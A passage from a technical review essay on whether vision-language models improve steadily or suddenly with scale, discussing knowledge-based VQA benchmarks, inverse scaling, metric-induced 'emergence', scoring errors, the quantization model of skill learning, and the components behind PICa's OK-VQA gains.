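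Some failures are not due to missing data. Min and colleagues picked questions that a model answered correctly in some of eight attempts but not all, which shows that it had the knowledge it needed. They took a failed attempt, inserted a sentence into the reasoning just before the first wrong guess, and let the model continue. A sentence that pointed out a telling detail, such as the keys that painters traditionally give to Saint Peter, raised accuracy by 13.3 points compared with inserting nothing, while a general description of the image raised it by only 2.1 points.

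They then trained the two Qwen3.5 models to look for such details, after removing from the training set every image whose entity appeared in a test. Each model's accuracy on the three naming tests rose by about 2 points on average. On SimpleVQA, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 45.1%, slightly above the 9-billion-parameter model without this training. So a model can improve on rare entities without learning about the tested ones, and coverage alone does not easily explain this. But 2 points is a small part of the gap. Even after training, the 9-billion-parameter model named fewer than a quarter of the entities in WorldVQA.

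### When more data adds little

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that more data may not help in *Rethinking Overlooked Aspects in Vision-Language Models*. They used between 1 million and 100 million image-text pairs from LAION-5B, a large web collection, to connect a vision encoder to ready-made backbones with 6 to 34 billion parameters. Scores on general image benchmarks hardly changed across this range and tended to fall beyond 50 million pairs. One 7-billion-parameter model lost 3.3 points on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test, between 20 million and 100 million pairs.

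Larger backbones did help, as a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model trained with 1 million pairs scored 3.0 points higher than the 7-billion one. These results agree with the steady view for model size but contradict a simple version of it for image data. Under Li and colleagues' law, a hundred times more multimodal data would add about 7 points on general benchmarks for an average backbone.

The quality of the data may explain the difference. Captions from the web are often vague or barely related to the image, and a million of them may be enough to teach a model how to use its vision encoder. Liu and colleagues also found that the choice of instruction data in the next stage of training mattered more than the amount. Training on all 37 candidate datasets, about six times as much data as in the 17 they selected, brought no improvement and sometimes made the model worse.

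This result is now mainly of historical interest, because later developers use far more image data and choose it more carefully. According to *Caption First, VQA Second* (Zou, Ge and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-VL was trained on 4.1 trillion multimodal tokens, but its successor, Qwen3-VL, was trained on only about 2.2 trillion. The paper cites this drop as a sign that the number of tokens explains little. This evidence is weak because the text data for the Qwen language models doubled over the same period, from 18 to 36 trillion tokens, and a better language model could make up for fewer images.

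### Changing what the data contain

Zou and colleagues make the most direct case for the coverage view. They argue that multimodal models improve when their training data contain more knowledge per example, and that the format of the data matters little. They tested this by training a model with about 3 billion parameters on different mixes of data while holding everything else constant.

Each run in the first set used about 100 billion tokens. In the standard mix, 28% of the data were captions, 17% were questions and answers about images, 40% were plain text, and the rest were other image tasks. One variant replaced the questions with captions of the same images. Another replaced them with questions that a program generated from those captions.

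The second set used about 50 billion tokens each, with data meant to contain more knowledge. A language model sorted images by content, paired those in the same broad category that differed in detail, and wrote one caption describing and comparing the two images in each pair. Another variant used long descriptions of three or more related images. The table gives average scores on nine general image benchmarks and three text benchmarks.

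| Training data | Tokens | Image benchmarks (%) | Text benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mix | 100 billion | 60.2 | 51.3 |
| Captions instead of questions | 100 billion | 59.7 | 50.6 |
| Questions written from captions | 100 billion | 60.5 | 51.2 |
| Standard mix | 50 billion | 59.3 | 49.6 |
| Paired captions instead of captions and questions | 50 billion | 59.2 | 50.9 |
| Long descriptions instead of captions and questions | 50 billion | 57.2 | 52.1 |
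| Paired captions instead of captions only | 50 billion | 60.2 | 52.8 |

The first three averages are within a point of one another, so question-and-answer data seem to add little that captions don't already provide. The one clear exception is MMBench, a multiple-choice test, where the model lost 5.1 points without questions in its training data and recovered most of the loss when it trained on questions written from captions. On the other eight benchmarks together, it did slightly better without the questions. Some practice at answering questions may therefore matter for certain tests, even if it doesn't matter where the questions come from.

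These runs provide little evidence about outside knowledge, however. Zou and colleagues instructed the captioning program not to infer anything the image doesn't show, such as a person's identity, and the question-writing program to avoid questions that need common sense. A question like the one about the teddy bear and the president would have broken both rules. The model's information about presidents came mostly from the plain text, which was the same in all three runs.

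The second set of runs tests the claim more directly but supports it only weakly. The best variant improved the image average by 1.0 points. If that gain is real, better captions helped about as much as doubling the tokens did for the standard mix. But about two-thirds of the gain came from one benchmark, MM-Vet, where the score rose by 5.8 points. The average gain on the other eight was 0.4 points, and the score fell by 0.4 on MMMU, the one of those eight that depends most on outside knowledge.

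The successful variant was also the one that kept the original questions. When paired captions replaced both the captions and the questions, the score was about a point lower and no better than with the standard mix. This is some evidence against the claim that format matters little.

Zou and colleagues measured knowledge by having a language model count the distinct objects, attributes, relationships and other details in each example. Paired captions averaged 32, compared with 22 for the standard data. But each paired caption covers two images, so the average per image is 16, fewer than in the standard data. "The cat is black" also counts as an item of knowledge, so the method measures descriptive detail more than coverage of rare facts.

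They also ran ten in-house tests of practical tasks, and the best variant raised the average score from 39.7% to 44.0%. Two tests of using a computer or phone screen account for about two-thirds of that rise, and nobody outside the company can check them. The score fell from 30.1% to 28.7% on the in-house object recognition test, which is the closest of the ten to entity recognition.

The most serious limitation is that all the models were the same size, so Zou and colleagues show at most that better data can raise the score of one small model. To show that coverage controls how much a model gains from scale, someone would have to train models of several sizes on both kinds of data and compare how fast their scores rise with size.

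### Larger models that do worse

Under the coverage view, a larger model can do worse than a smaller one on some subjects. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for this pattern, called inverse scaling. They tested 19 models, ranging from about 1 billion to 241 billion parameters, from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2). Each model was tested on 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks.

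They divided the benchmarks into topics, such as organic chemistry or jigsaw puzzles, and compared every pair of models within a family on each topic that had at least 20 questions. For each pair, they counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracted those that only the larger one got right. They classed a difference of 5 or more as inverse scaling. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%.

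Some of these cases are convincing. On BLINK's jigsaw puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL correctly answered 45 questions that a 30-billion-parameter version got wrong, while the reverse happened on only 9. Others could easily be luck. On surveying and mapping, the smaller model alone was right on 54 questions and the larger alone on 49. If the two models were equally good, the smaller would lead by at least that much about a third of the time.

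Saxena and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They selected the cases from the same results that they then tested for significance, and many of the comparisons share models and questions. Of the 375 cases, 133 pass an ordinary significance test, but only 16 pass after a correction for all 10,434 comparisons. With the same kind of correction, the larger model is significantly better in 2,478 comparisons.

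One of their most striking examples also looks like chance. On 29 MMMU questions about the mechanics of materials, InternVL3.5's score rises to 62.1% at 38 billion parameters, then falls to 27.6% at 241 billion. But on the 364 questions about the same topic in MMMU's test set, no pair of InternVL3.5 models meets the threshold for inverse scaling.

The reversals are also concentrated in tests that need little outside knowledge. They make up 14.4% of comparisons on BLINK, which mostly tests visual perception, but only 2.3% on MMMU and 1.2% on ScienceQA. The table shows how differently the overall scores behave in the Qwen3-VL family. (The 30- and 235-billion versions use only about 3 and 22 billion parameters at a time.)

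| Qwen3-VL parameters | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 30 billion | 32 billion | 235 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU test set (%) | 41.6 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 56.0 | 57.0 | 64.2 |
| BLINK (%) | 54.7 | 66.4 | 65.9 | 62.4 | 66.7 | 68.8 |

Supporters of the steady view can point to the MMMU row, where every larger model in all four families scored higher on the test set than the next smaller one. From the smallest to the largest version, both Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 gained about 11 points per tenfold increase in total parameters. The larger model scored higher in 74.8% of comparisons across all topics and benchmarks. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest models in the three families with more than two sizes, they found inverse scaling in 9 of 666 comparisons. A forecaster who cares about the overall score over a wide range of sizes can mostly ignore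 these reversals.

On MME's yes-or-no questions, the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 beat the 14-billion version on celebrities, landmarks and artworks, which matters to anyone who needs a model to recognise particular things. On celebrities, the smaller model correctly answered 31 questions that the larger one got wrong, while the reverse happened on 6. The larger model's lower scores in three related categories suggest a real weakness. Differences in training data might explain it, as the coverage view would suggest, but Saxena and colleagues note that models in one family can also differ in their vision encoders and later tuning.

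They also suggest that larger models may be more easily misled by plausible wrong options. When they told the models to reason step by step, the smaller model's median advantage in the 375 cases fell from 8 questions to none. Some of that drop was to be expected, because when cases are chosen for an unusually large difference, the difference tends to shrink on any retest. In many of the cases the smaller model also got worse, so the gap could close without the larger one improving.

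Other questions seem hardly to respond to model size. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 models from five series, with backbones of 1 to 72 billion parameters, on questions about high-resolution images. They also varied the image size and tracked each question separately within each series. In 30.7% of these question-series pairs, average accuracy across all settings was below 20%. For those pairs, the probability that models assigned to the correct option rose by only 1.4 percentage points between the settings with the least and the most compute, compared with 23.9 points for questions of medium difficulty.

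Part of that contrast comes from how they sorted the questions, because a question with a very low average can't have improved much over most of the range. Some of the questions may also have wrong reference answers. The hard questions tested close inspection and reasoning, and required few outside facts. The skill a question required explained 37% of the variation in the error that scaling could not remove, while the type of scene explained only 8%. Missing facts are therefore unlikely to be the main reason that scaling helps so little on these questions.

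## How scoring can create jumps and averaging can hide them

A benchmark score is an average of the marks on individual answers. Marking can make a gradual improvement look like a jump, and averaging can hide thousands of separate jumps in a smooth curve. The evidence for both the steady and sudden views comes mostly from curves of overall scores, so either view could be based on a misreading of them.

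### All-or-nothing marking

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported jumps come from the metric, meaning the rule that turns answers into scores. They start from a loss that falls smoothly as models grow. The probability *p* that a model picks the right token then rises smoothly too. An exact-match test gives credit only if every token in the answer is right. If the answer has *L* tokens and errors are independent, the chance of credit is

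$$P(\text{exact match}) \approx p^L$$

| Probability of each token (*p*) | 1 token (%) | 2 tokens (%) | 10 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 25 | 0.1 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 36 | 0.6 |
| 0.70 | 70 | 49 | 2.8 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 64 | 10.7 |
| 0.90 | 90 | 81 | 34.9 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 90 | 59.9 |

For a ten-token answer, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about 11 points to exact-match accuracy, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 49. Over the same range, the expected number of wrong tokens, *L*(1 − *p*), falls from 5 to 2 and then to 0.5, in proportion to the rise in *p*. The accuracy figures assume that token errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

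Suppose the smallest model has a *p* of 0.5 and each tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss.

| Size relative to the smallest model | 1 token (%) | 2 tokens (%) | 10 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 71 | 50 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 84 | 71 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 92 | 84 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 96 | 92 | 64.8 |

Even the ten-token score takes several tenfold increases in scale to climb, so exact-match scoring alone produces an accelerating curve rather than a step. The curve looks like a step if developers skip model sizes. For example, a chart with only the second and fourth models would jump from 3% to 42%.

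A small test set also makes gains look more sudden. A model that answers 0.1% of questions correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so readers may conclude that it lacks the ability altogether.

### Testing the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact-match scoring, scores on answers of four or five digits rose sharply at the largest size. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions, and every model then scored above chance on exact match.

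"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the published claims of emergence on BIG-bench came from two of its 39 preferred metrics: exact string match and a multiple-choice grade that gives one point if the right option has the highest probability. That share would be less striking if most BIG-bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. Some jumps could also be found by luck, since at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give some 88,000 curves to search.

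The vision experiments show most directly that a metric can create a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues chose vision because they knew of no abrupt gains in vision models. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on a standard collection of small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then invented a metric that counts only the images rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, the same networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to rebuild images.

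They got the same effect with transformers that classify handwritten characters and with LeNet, an early image network, on handwritten digits. Accuracy on single images rose smoothly with network size. When a network scored only if it classified every image in a group of up to five correctly, the curve became much sharper, especially when they plotted only a few model sizes.

These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that scoring caused any particular published jump. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may still have emergent abilities.

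### Short answers leave little room for this effect

Exact-match scoring should do little to make gains look sudden on OK-VQA or on A-OKVQA's direct-answer task, because the answers are short. In the original VQA dataset, 89.32% of answers were a single word, according to *VQA* (2015). Answers to knowledge-based questions are usually one or two words, such as "cab" or "Teddy Roosevelt".

A word can consist of more than one token, and the model must also stop after the answer, but *L* will still usually be nearer 2 than 10. In the invented example, the two-token score rises by 25 points at the first step and by only 8 at the last, so exact match would not hide early progress. Soft accuracy is even less strict because it gives partial credit.

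VCR's paired score is a mild case of the same effect. The effect would be stronger on a benchmark that required long written chains of reasoning and gave no credit for a chain with a wrong step. Scores on such a benchmark could stay near zero while the models steadily improved.

### Right answers in the wrong form

In knowledge-based VQA, answer format is a bigger problem than answer length. A model scores zero if it answers the teddy bear question correctly but in a full sentence.

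Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, measured how often official scores differed from human judgments. Five people judged each of about 22,000 answers that four models had given to questions from OK-VQA and two other datasets. For 16.33% of the answers, at least four of the five people judged the answer correct although its official score was below 50%. The opposite error, a high official score for an answer that people rejected, occurred for only 1.72%. The undervalued answers had scored 0 or 30%, so giving them full marks would raise the average score by 11 to 16 points.

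They sorted 400 of the undervalued answers by cause, a quarter of them from OK-VQA. Some answers had more than one cause. In 34% of cases the question had several good answers, such as "balance" and "pushing" for what ski sticks are for. In 28% the model gave more or less detail than the annotators, and in 21% it used a synonym. Trivial differences, such as singular versus plural, accounted for about 6%. The human judges were wrong in about 8%, so the true rate of undervalued answers is a little lower than 16%.

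The official score fits some models' answers better than others', so it can change the shape of the curve as well as lower it. The table shows how closely two kinds of marking agreed with the human judges on OK-VQA. A value of 1 would mean that the marking and the judges ranked the answers in the same order. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, did the marking in the last column by comparing each answer with the reference answers.

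| Model | Official score | Marking by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| PromptCap | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| BLIP, fine-tuned on VG-QA | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| BLIP, fine-tuned on VQAv2 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The official score agreed much less with human judges on BLIP-2 and PromptCap, which write more freely and had not been trained on a VQA dataset for this test. The judges also gave these two models a higher average score, 76% compared with 53% for the BLIP models. A chart that moves from fine-tuned models to ones that write more freely could therefore understate the improvement.

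Automatic scoring can rank two models in the wrong order. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) compares two versions of a model called ViLBERT, one that picks from a fixed list of answers and one that writes its own. The fixed-list version usually did better under automatic scoring, but the writing version did better on every test set when people marked the answers. Human marking raised accuracy by up to 33.5%, and the writing version gained more.

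Scoring errors are a bigger problem for benchmarks with a single reference answer. *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023) reports that exact match agreed with human judgement in only 68% of cases, and that all the disagreements were correct answers marked wrong. The benchmark therefore uses a trained network to check whether two answers mean the same thing. This network disagreed with people in only about 4% of cases.

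Automatic marking is more reliable for averages than for single answers. On text questions about local knowledge, *CUS-QA* (2025) reports correlations above 0.85 between simple word-matching scores and human judgement when comparing whole systems, but weaker agreement on individual answers. For questions about images, marking by a language model was the most reliable method, but it also makes mistakes. In Mañas and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 sometimes rewarded a model for naming what the image already shows, for example by accepting "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?"

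Scores can jump if models learn the accepted answer format at a particular size. Suppose three models, each ten times larger than the last, know 50, 60 and 70% of the answers, but give 20, 20 and 95% of their replies in that format. If knowledge and format are independent, the models score 10, 12 and 66.5%. Continuing the trend from the two smaller models would give 14% for the largest, so its score would count as a sudden rise, although knowledge increased by 10 points each time. PICa's large gain from a single solved example suggests that effects of this size are realistic.

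Fine-tuning all the models on the benchmark, as Steiner and colleagues did with PaliGemma 2, removes most of this problem, and solved examples in the prompt help too. The risk is highest in zero-shot comparisons between models with different instruction tuning, where style may explain a change of a few points in either direction.

### Multiple choice near the level of guessing

Multiple choice hides the first signs of knowledge. If a model knows a share *q* of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its expected score is

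$$\text{score} = q + \frac{1-q}{4}$$

On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that knows 3% of the answers and guesses the rest should score 27.25%. If the test has 500 questions, a model that guesses every time would do at least that well about once in eight attempts. The early part of the curve can therefore look flat even though knowledge is increasing. OK-VQA asks for direct answers, so guessing scores close to zero and small amounts of knowledge are easier to detect.

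The real floor may also be higher than 25%. CLIP picked the right A-OKVQA option more than half the time without seeing the question, so a model might stay near 54% for a while before it starts to use any outside knowledge. The floor may instead be lower, since a model that doesn't name one of the options scores zero. In Zhao and colleagues' MMLU runs, learning to name an option alone raised the score by about 25 points.

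Above the floor, a single question still changes from wrong to right in one step, when the right option becomes more probable than every wrong one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied why this makes scores hard to predict even when loss is easy to predict. They tested five families of text models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, across many combinations of model size and amount of training.

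They traced how a score is calculated, starting with the probability the model gives to the right answer out of everything it could write. The next step keeps only the available options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Finally, the model gets a point if the right option has the highest probability.

With each stage of scoring, the results for individual questions followed training compute less closely. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the rescaling, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and converting the results to right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

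The wrong options cause the problem because, as models improve, they usually give more probability to plausible wrong answers as well as to the right one. Two hypothetical models answering A-OKVQA's question about the man with the bags illustrate this.

| Option | Smaller model (%) | Larger model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cab (right) | 2 | 10 |
| Train | 1 | 12 |
| Delivery | 0.5 | 2 |
| Skateboarder | 0.5 | 1 |
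| Cab's share of the four options | 50 | 40 |

The larger model is five times as likely to write "cab" unprompted, so its loss on that answer is lower. But it has also learned that people with bags often wait for trains, so it gets the question wrong. To predict its score from its loss, a forecaster would also need the probability of each wrong option.

These fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions, because a shift in probability between two wrong options changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right answer, which makes them hard to predict even though they tend to rise with it. This weakens the case for forecasting A-OKVQA's multiple-choice score or MMMU from loss alone. It matters less for Li and colleagues'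 formula, which predicts average accuracy directly from the backbone's scores on text benchmarks.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

If metrics alone caused jumps, continuous metrics, which change with every small improvement, should remove them. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that the jumps disappeared for Google's LaMDA models on BIG-bench when they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better.

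However, the Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. A model that picks one of four options at random with full confidence averages 1.5. One that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though it knows no more. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement could have come from becoming less overconfident.

Du and colleagues encountered this problem on MMLU. The Brier score was falling before their models reached the loss threshold, but they warn that a lower score does not always mean better performance on the task. The average probability of the right option is better evidence that the flat stretch was real, because it is 25% for both kinds of guesser and began to rise only at the threshold.

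Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on their clusters of lucky and unlucky training runs. For addition, they replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change. The runs still fell into two clusters. The MMLU runs also split in two when the team measured loss instead of accuracy, and a statistical test gave a probability below 0.1% that such a split would occur by chance. These results show that a real split is possible, but they don't show how common it is in large models.

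*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point. These measures capture general features of language, so the result has little bearing on whether a model suddenly learns facts. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all of them.

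Other critics accept that partial credit smooths the curve but doubt that it measures what matters. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* gives the example of 100 plus 278, where an answer of 376 is much closer to the truth than −9.34. It also reports a reply from Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. The same is true of most facts. Someone who asks which president the toy bear is named after isn't helped by a model that gives Roosevelt a probability of 30% and then answers "Taft".

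*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers may identify a smooth metric only after they have seen the jump, and that the metric may not predict the score people care about. This objection is fairly weak for OK-VQA. When answers are one or two tokens long, a forecaster can convert *p* into an approximate exact-match score, and the two curves have similar shapes. The objection is stronger for multiple choice, where the probability of the right answer does not determine the score.

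### Skills learned one at a time

Averaging can hide jumps. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which is either learned or not. In this account, models learn the most useful quanta first, and the overall loss falls smoothly because it averages over a huge number of these small jumps.

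In their model, the *k*-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to

$$p_k \propto \frac{1}{k^{\alpha+1}}$$

where α is a positive constant. A model learns a skill once the training data contain some threshold number of examples that need it, τ. With *D* examples in total, the last skill learned, number *n*, is the one for which *D* × *p*ₙ = τ, so *n* grows in proportion to (*D*/τ)^(1/(α+1)). If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount where it is needed, the loss still to be removed is the combined frequency of the skills not yet learned, which is proportional to *n*^(−α). Together these give a power law in the amount of data,

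$$\text{loss} - \text{minimum loss} \propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

For model size, they assume that each skill takes up the same number of parameters. The number of skills a model can hold is then proportional to its parameter count *N*, and the remaining loss is proportional to *N*^(−α).

To see how this would affect a benchmark, suppose there are 100,000 facts whose frequency falls as 1/rank. The most common fact appears in one document in 1,000, and the tenth most common in one in 10,000. Assume also that a model knows nothing of a fact until the fact has appeared 100 times, and then knows it completely. In *D* documents, the fact of rank *r* appears *D*/(1,000 × *r*) times, so the model knows every fact up to rank *D*/100,000.

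| Training documents | Facts learned | Score if common facts come up more often (%) | Score if every fact is equally likely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 24.2 | 0.01 |
| 10 million | 100 | 42.9 | 0.1 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 61.9 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 81.0 | 10 |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |

In the third column, the number of questions about each fact is proportional to the fact's frequency in the training documents. The score rises by about 19 points with every tenfold increase in data, an almost perfect log-linear trend, even though the model learned each fact in a jump. In the last column, each of the 100,000 facts has the same number of questions. The score stays close to zero for a long time and then rises by 90 points in the final step.

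The model and its training are the same in the third and last columns, so whether the curve is steady or sudden can depend entirely on which facts the benchmark covers. Benchmarks about everyday scenes are probably closer to the third column, and those about rare entities to the last. OK-VQA limits how often an answer can repeat, which shifts it somewhat towards rarer facts.

An average still shows a jump if many questions depend on the same skill or on skills that are about equally common. Answer format is an extreme case, because almost every question requires it. Michaud and colleagues therefore expect performance to improve smoothly on tasks whose skills range from common to rare, and suddenly on tasks that need a single skill or several of similar frequency.

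*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that pooling easy and hard questions in one benchmark can also make progress look more sudden than it is. If a model has learned the easy half but barely started on the hard half, the overall score stays at 50% before rising again. Plotting a separate curve for each half would explain the flat stretch.

### Evidence for and against learning in jumps

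Michaud and colleagues first checked their theory on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones had an odd or even sum. Some subtasks appeared far more often than others. The network learned each one abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while its average loss followed a smooth power law. This shows the mechanism can work, but the researchers built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data.

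Results on real language were more mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for Pythia, a family of public text models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. For some tokens the loss fell abruptly at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. The researchers suggest that predicting such tokens takes several skills, each learned at a different size. This explanation would reconcile the results with the theory, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any gradual curve could be the sum of enough small steps.

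They call the idea that everything models learn is discrete "probably our riskiest assumption". An underlying smooth process might be a simpler explanation. With one training run per size, some of the abrupt changes could also be noise.

Grouping tokens that seemed to use the same parts of a small Pythia model gave some indirect support for the theory. If the theory is right, the size of these groups should fall with rank at a rate that matches how fast the loss falls with model size. The expected exponent was −1.08, and the measured one was about −1.24. The difference is within the estimated error of at least 0.2, but an error that large would also be consistent with quite different theories.

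*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also points out that when frequency is exactly 1/rank, α is zero and the theory predicts no power-law improvement with model size, contrary to what researchers observe. The example with 100,000 facts avoids this problem only because its list is finite. The exponent for Pythia implies frequencies very close to 1/rank but slightly steeper, so the example is a reasonable approximation over the range in the table. The paper also reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps.

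If models came to recall each fact more reliably by degrees, the average would look much the same. The invented formula for rare facts in the discussion of training data also gives a smooth overall curve. Fitting curves more closely to average scores therefore won't show whether models learn facts suddenly or gradually.

### Following each question through training

Researchers could settle whether the gains are steady or sudden by scoring each question at many checkpoints, or saved snapshots, of one model family. At each checkpoint, they would need to record whether the model answered correctly and the probability it gave to every accepted answer and any listed wrong options. They should also count replies in an unusable format separately and repeat some training runs with different random seeds.

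If models learn facts gradually, the probability of the right answer to a typical question should rise over a wide range of amounts of training data. If they learn each fact suddenly, that probability should rise within a narrow range, at a different point for each question and earlier for facts that are common in the data. If overall ability truly jumped, many questions would improve at the same checkpoint. This would happen in repeated runs and would appear in the probabilities as well as the scores.

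Some of the necessary data exist for text. Schaeffer and colleagues scored individual questions at eight checkpoints of each of eight Pythia model sizes, but they measured how consistently scores rose with compute, not how abruptly. A probability that rises slowly and then jumps can have the same rank correlation with compute as one that rises evenly. Du and colleagues had much more closely spaced checkpoints but reported averages for whole benchmarks.

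Doing this for knowledge-based VQA would take more compute, because researchers would have to attach a vision encoder to every text checkpoint and repeat the visual training. Han and colleagues have already done that for 40 backbones that differ in size and amount of training text. A first step that needs no new training would be to test those models on OK-VQA and publish the result for each question, though they cover only eight amounts of text, too few to distinguish a very steep rise from a jump.

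## How much of the rise was due to scale

A new record on OK-VQA rarely comes from a larger model alone. Developers have usually also changed how they feed the image to the language model, how many solved examples they give it and which data they train it on. A jump in the record therefore may not be due to scale. PICa is a good test case. In September 2021 it raised the best score from 39.4% to 48.0%, with a language model far larger than those in earlier systems.

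### Frozen and PICa

The nearest comparison from the same year is Frozen, from *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) attached a new vision encoder to a 7-billion-parameter language model. They trained only the encoder, on about 3 million captioned images, and left the language model unchanged. The captions had general words such as "person" in place of proper names, so any knowledge of particular people had to come from the language model.

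Frozen scored 12.6% on OK-VQA, 35.4 points below PICa. Size is only one possible reason for the gap. PICa's language model, GPT-3, has 25 times as many parameters as Frozen's, but PICa also used 16 solved examples to Frozen's four, selected them for similarity to the question and chose the best of several answers. The table instead compares Frozen with PICa's basic version, which uses a caption and randomly chosen examples. Scores are in per cent.

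| Solved examples | Frozen, 400 million parameters | Frozen, 7 billion | PICa basic, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 9.7 | 32.4 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 12.6 | 37.6 |
| 16 | – | – | 42.0 |

With four examples each, the gap shrinks to 25.0 points. The two Frozen models differ only in their language model, and the score rises by 4.8 points for each tenfold increase in that model's size. If that trend held up to 175 billion parameters, the score would be 19.3%, about half of PICa's. Two small models are a poor basis for extrapolating that far, but their results don't suggest that size explains most of the gap.

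Flamingo is stronger evidence against size as the main explanation. Its smallest version scored 43.3% with four examples, 30.7 points more than Frozen, although its language model had only 1.4 billion parameters. Alayrac and colleagues also kept the language model frozen, but they used a much stronger vision encoder, added new layers throughout the language model, and trained on 43 million web pages and about 2 billion captioned images. Frozen's low score therefore reflects how poorly it passed image information to the language model, and is little evidence of how much knowledge a model of that size contains.

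Frozen also had trouble with the form of the answers. When Tsimpoukelli and colleagues mixed questions from VQA-v2 into the training, the score without solved examples rose from 5.9% to 19.6%. In a version trained on blacked-out images, the same change raised it from 3.3% to 12.5%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore did not depend on seeing the images, and most of that probably came from practice at giving short answers.

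### The parts of PICa's score

Yang and colleagues tested PICa with and without most of its parts, so it is possible to build up its 48.0% step by step.

| Version of PICa | Score (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, 16 random examples | 24.2 | – |
| With a caption of the image | 42.0 | 17.8 |
| With a list of image tags as well | 43.3 | 1.3 |
| With examples chosen for similarity | 46.5 | 3.2 |
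| With the best of five answers | 48.0 | 1.5 |

The last three steps add 6.0 points and need no larger model. Without them, PICa would have beaten the previous record holder, MAVEx, by 2.6 points instead of 8.6. That smaller lead understates what GPT-3 contributed, because MAVEx had trained on the benchmark and could look up facts, while basic PICa had 16 randomly chosen examples and no search.

The choice of examples alone could change PICa's score by about 9 points. PICa scored 40.1% when its examples were the least similar questions, and 49.1% when they were chosen for having both similar questions and similar correct answers. A real system could not use the second method because it would not know the correct answer in advance.

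Including any example in the prompt mattered even more, probably because it showed GPT-3 what kind of answer to give. With a caption but no examples, GPT-3 scored 17.5%, lower than the 24.2% it scored with 16 examples and no information about the image. Adding one random example raised the captioned score to 32.4%.

The effects of size and prompting also interact. Four solved examples added 2.6 points for the smaller Frozen model, 6.7 for the larger one and 20.1 for PICa. Flamingo's results also suggest that larger language models make better use of examples. If so, part of the gain from prompting depends on size.

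The comparison with Frozen shows that a very large language model can beat specially trained systems when it gets only a written description of the image. The comparison cannot show how much worse a smaller GPT-3 would have done, because Yang and colleagues used only the version with 175 billion parameters.

### Better methods around the same GPT-3

Over the next 18 months, four systems kept a GPT-3 model and changed the components around it. In *KAT*, Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-3 for a tentative answer and a reason for it, and used CLIP to match parts of the image against a set of about 420,000 Wikidata entries. T5, a much smaller language model, then generated the final answer from both sources. They fine-tuned T5 on OK-VQA and also tested it with each source separately.

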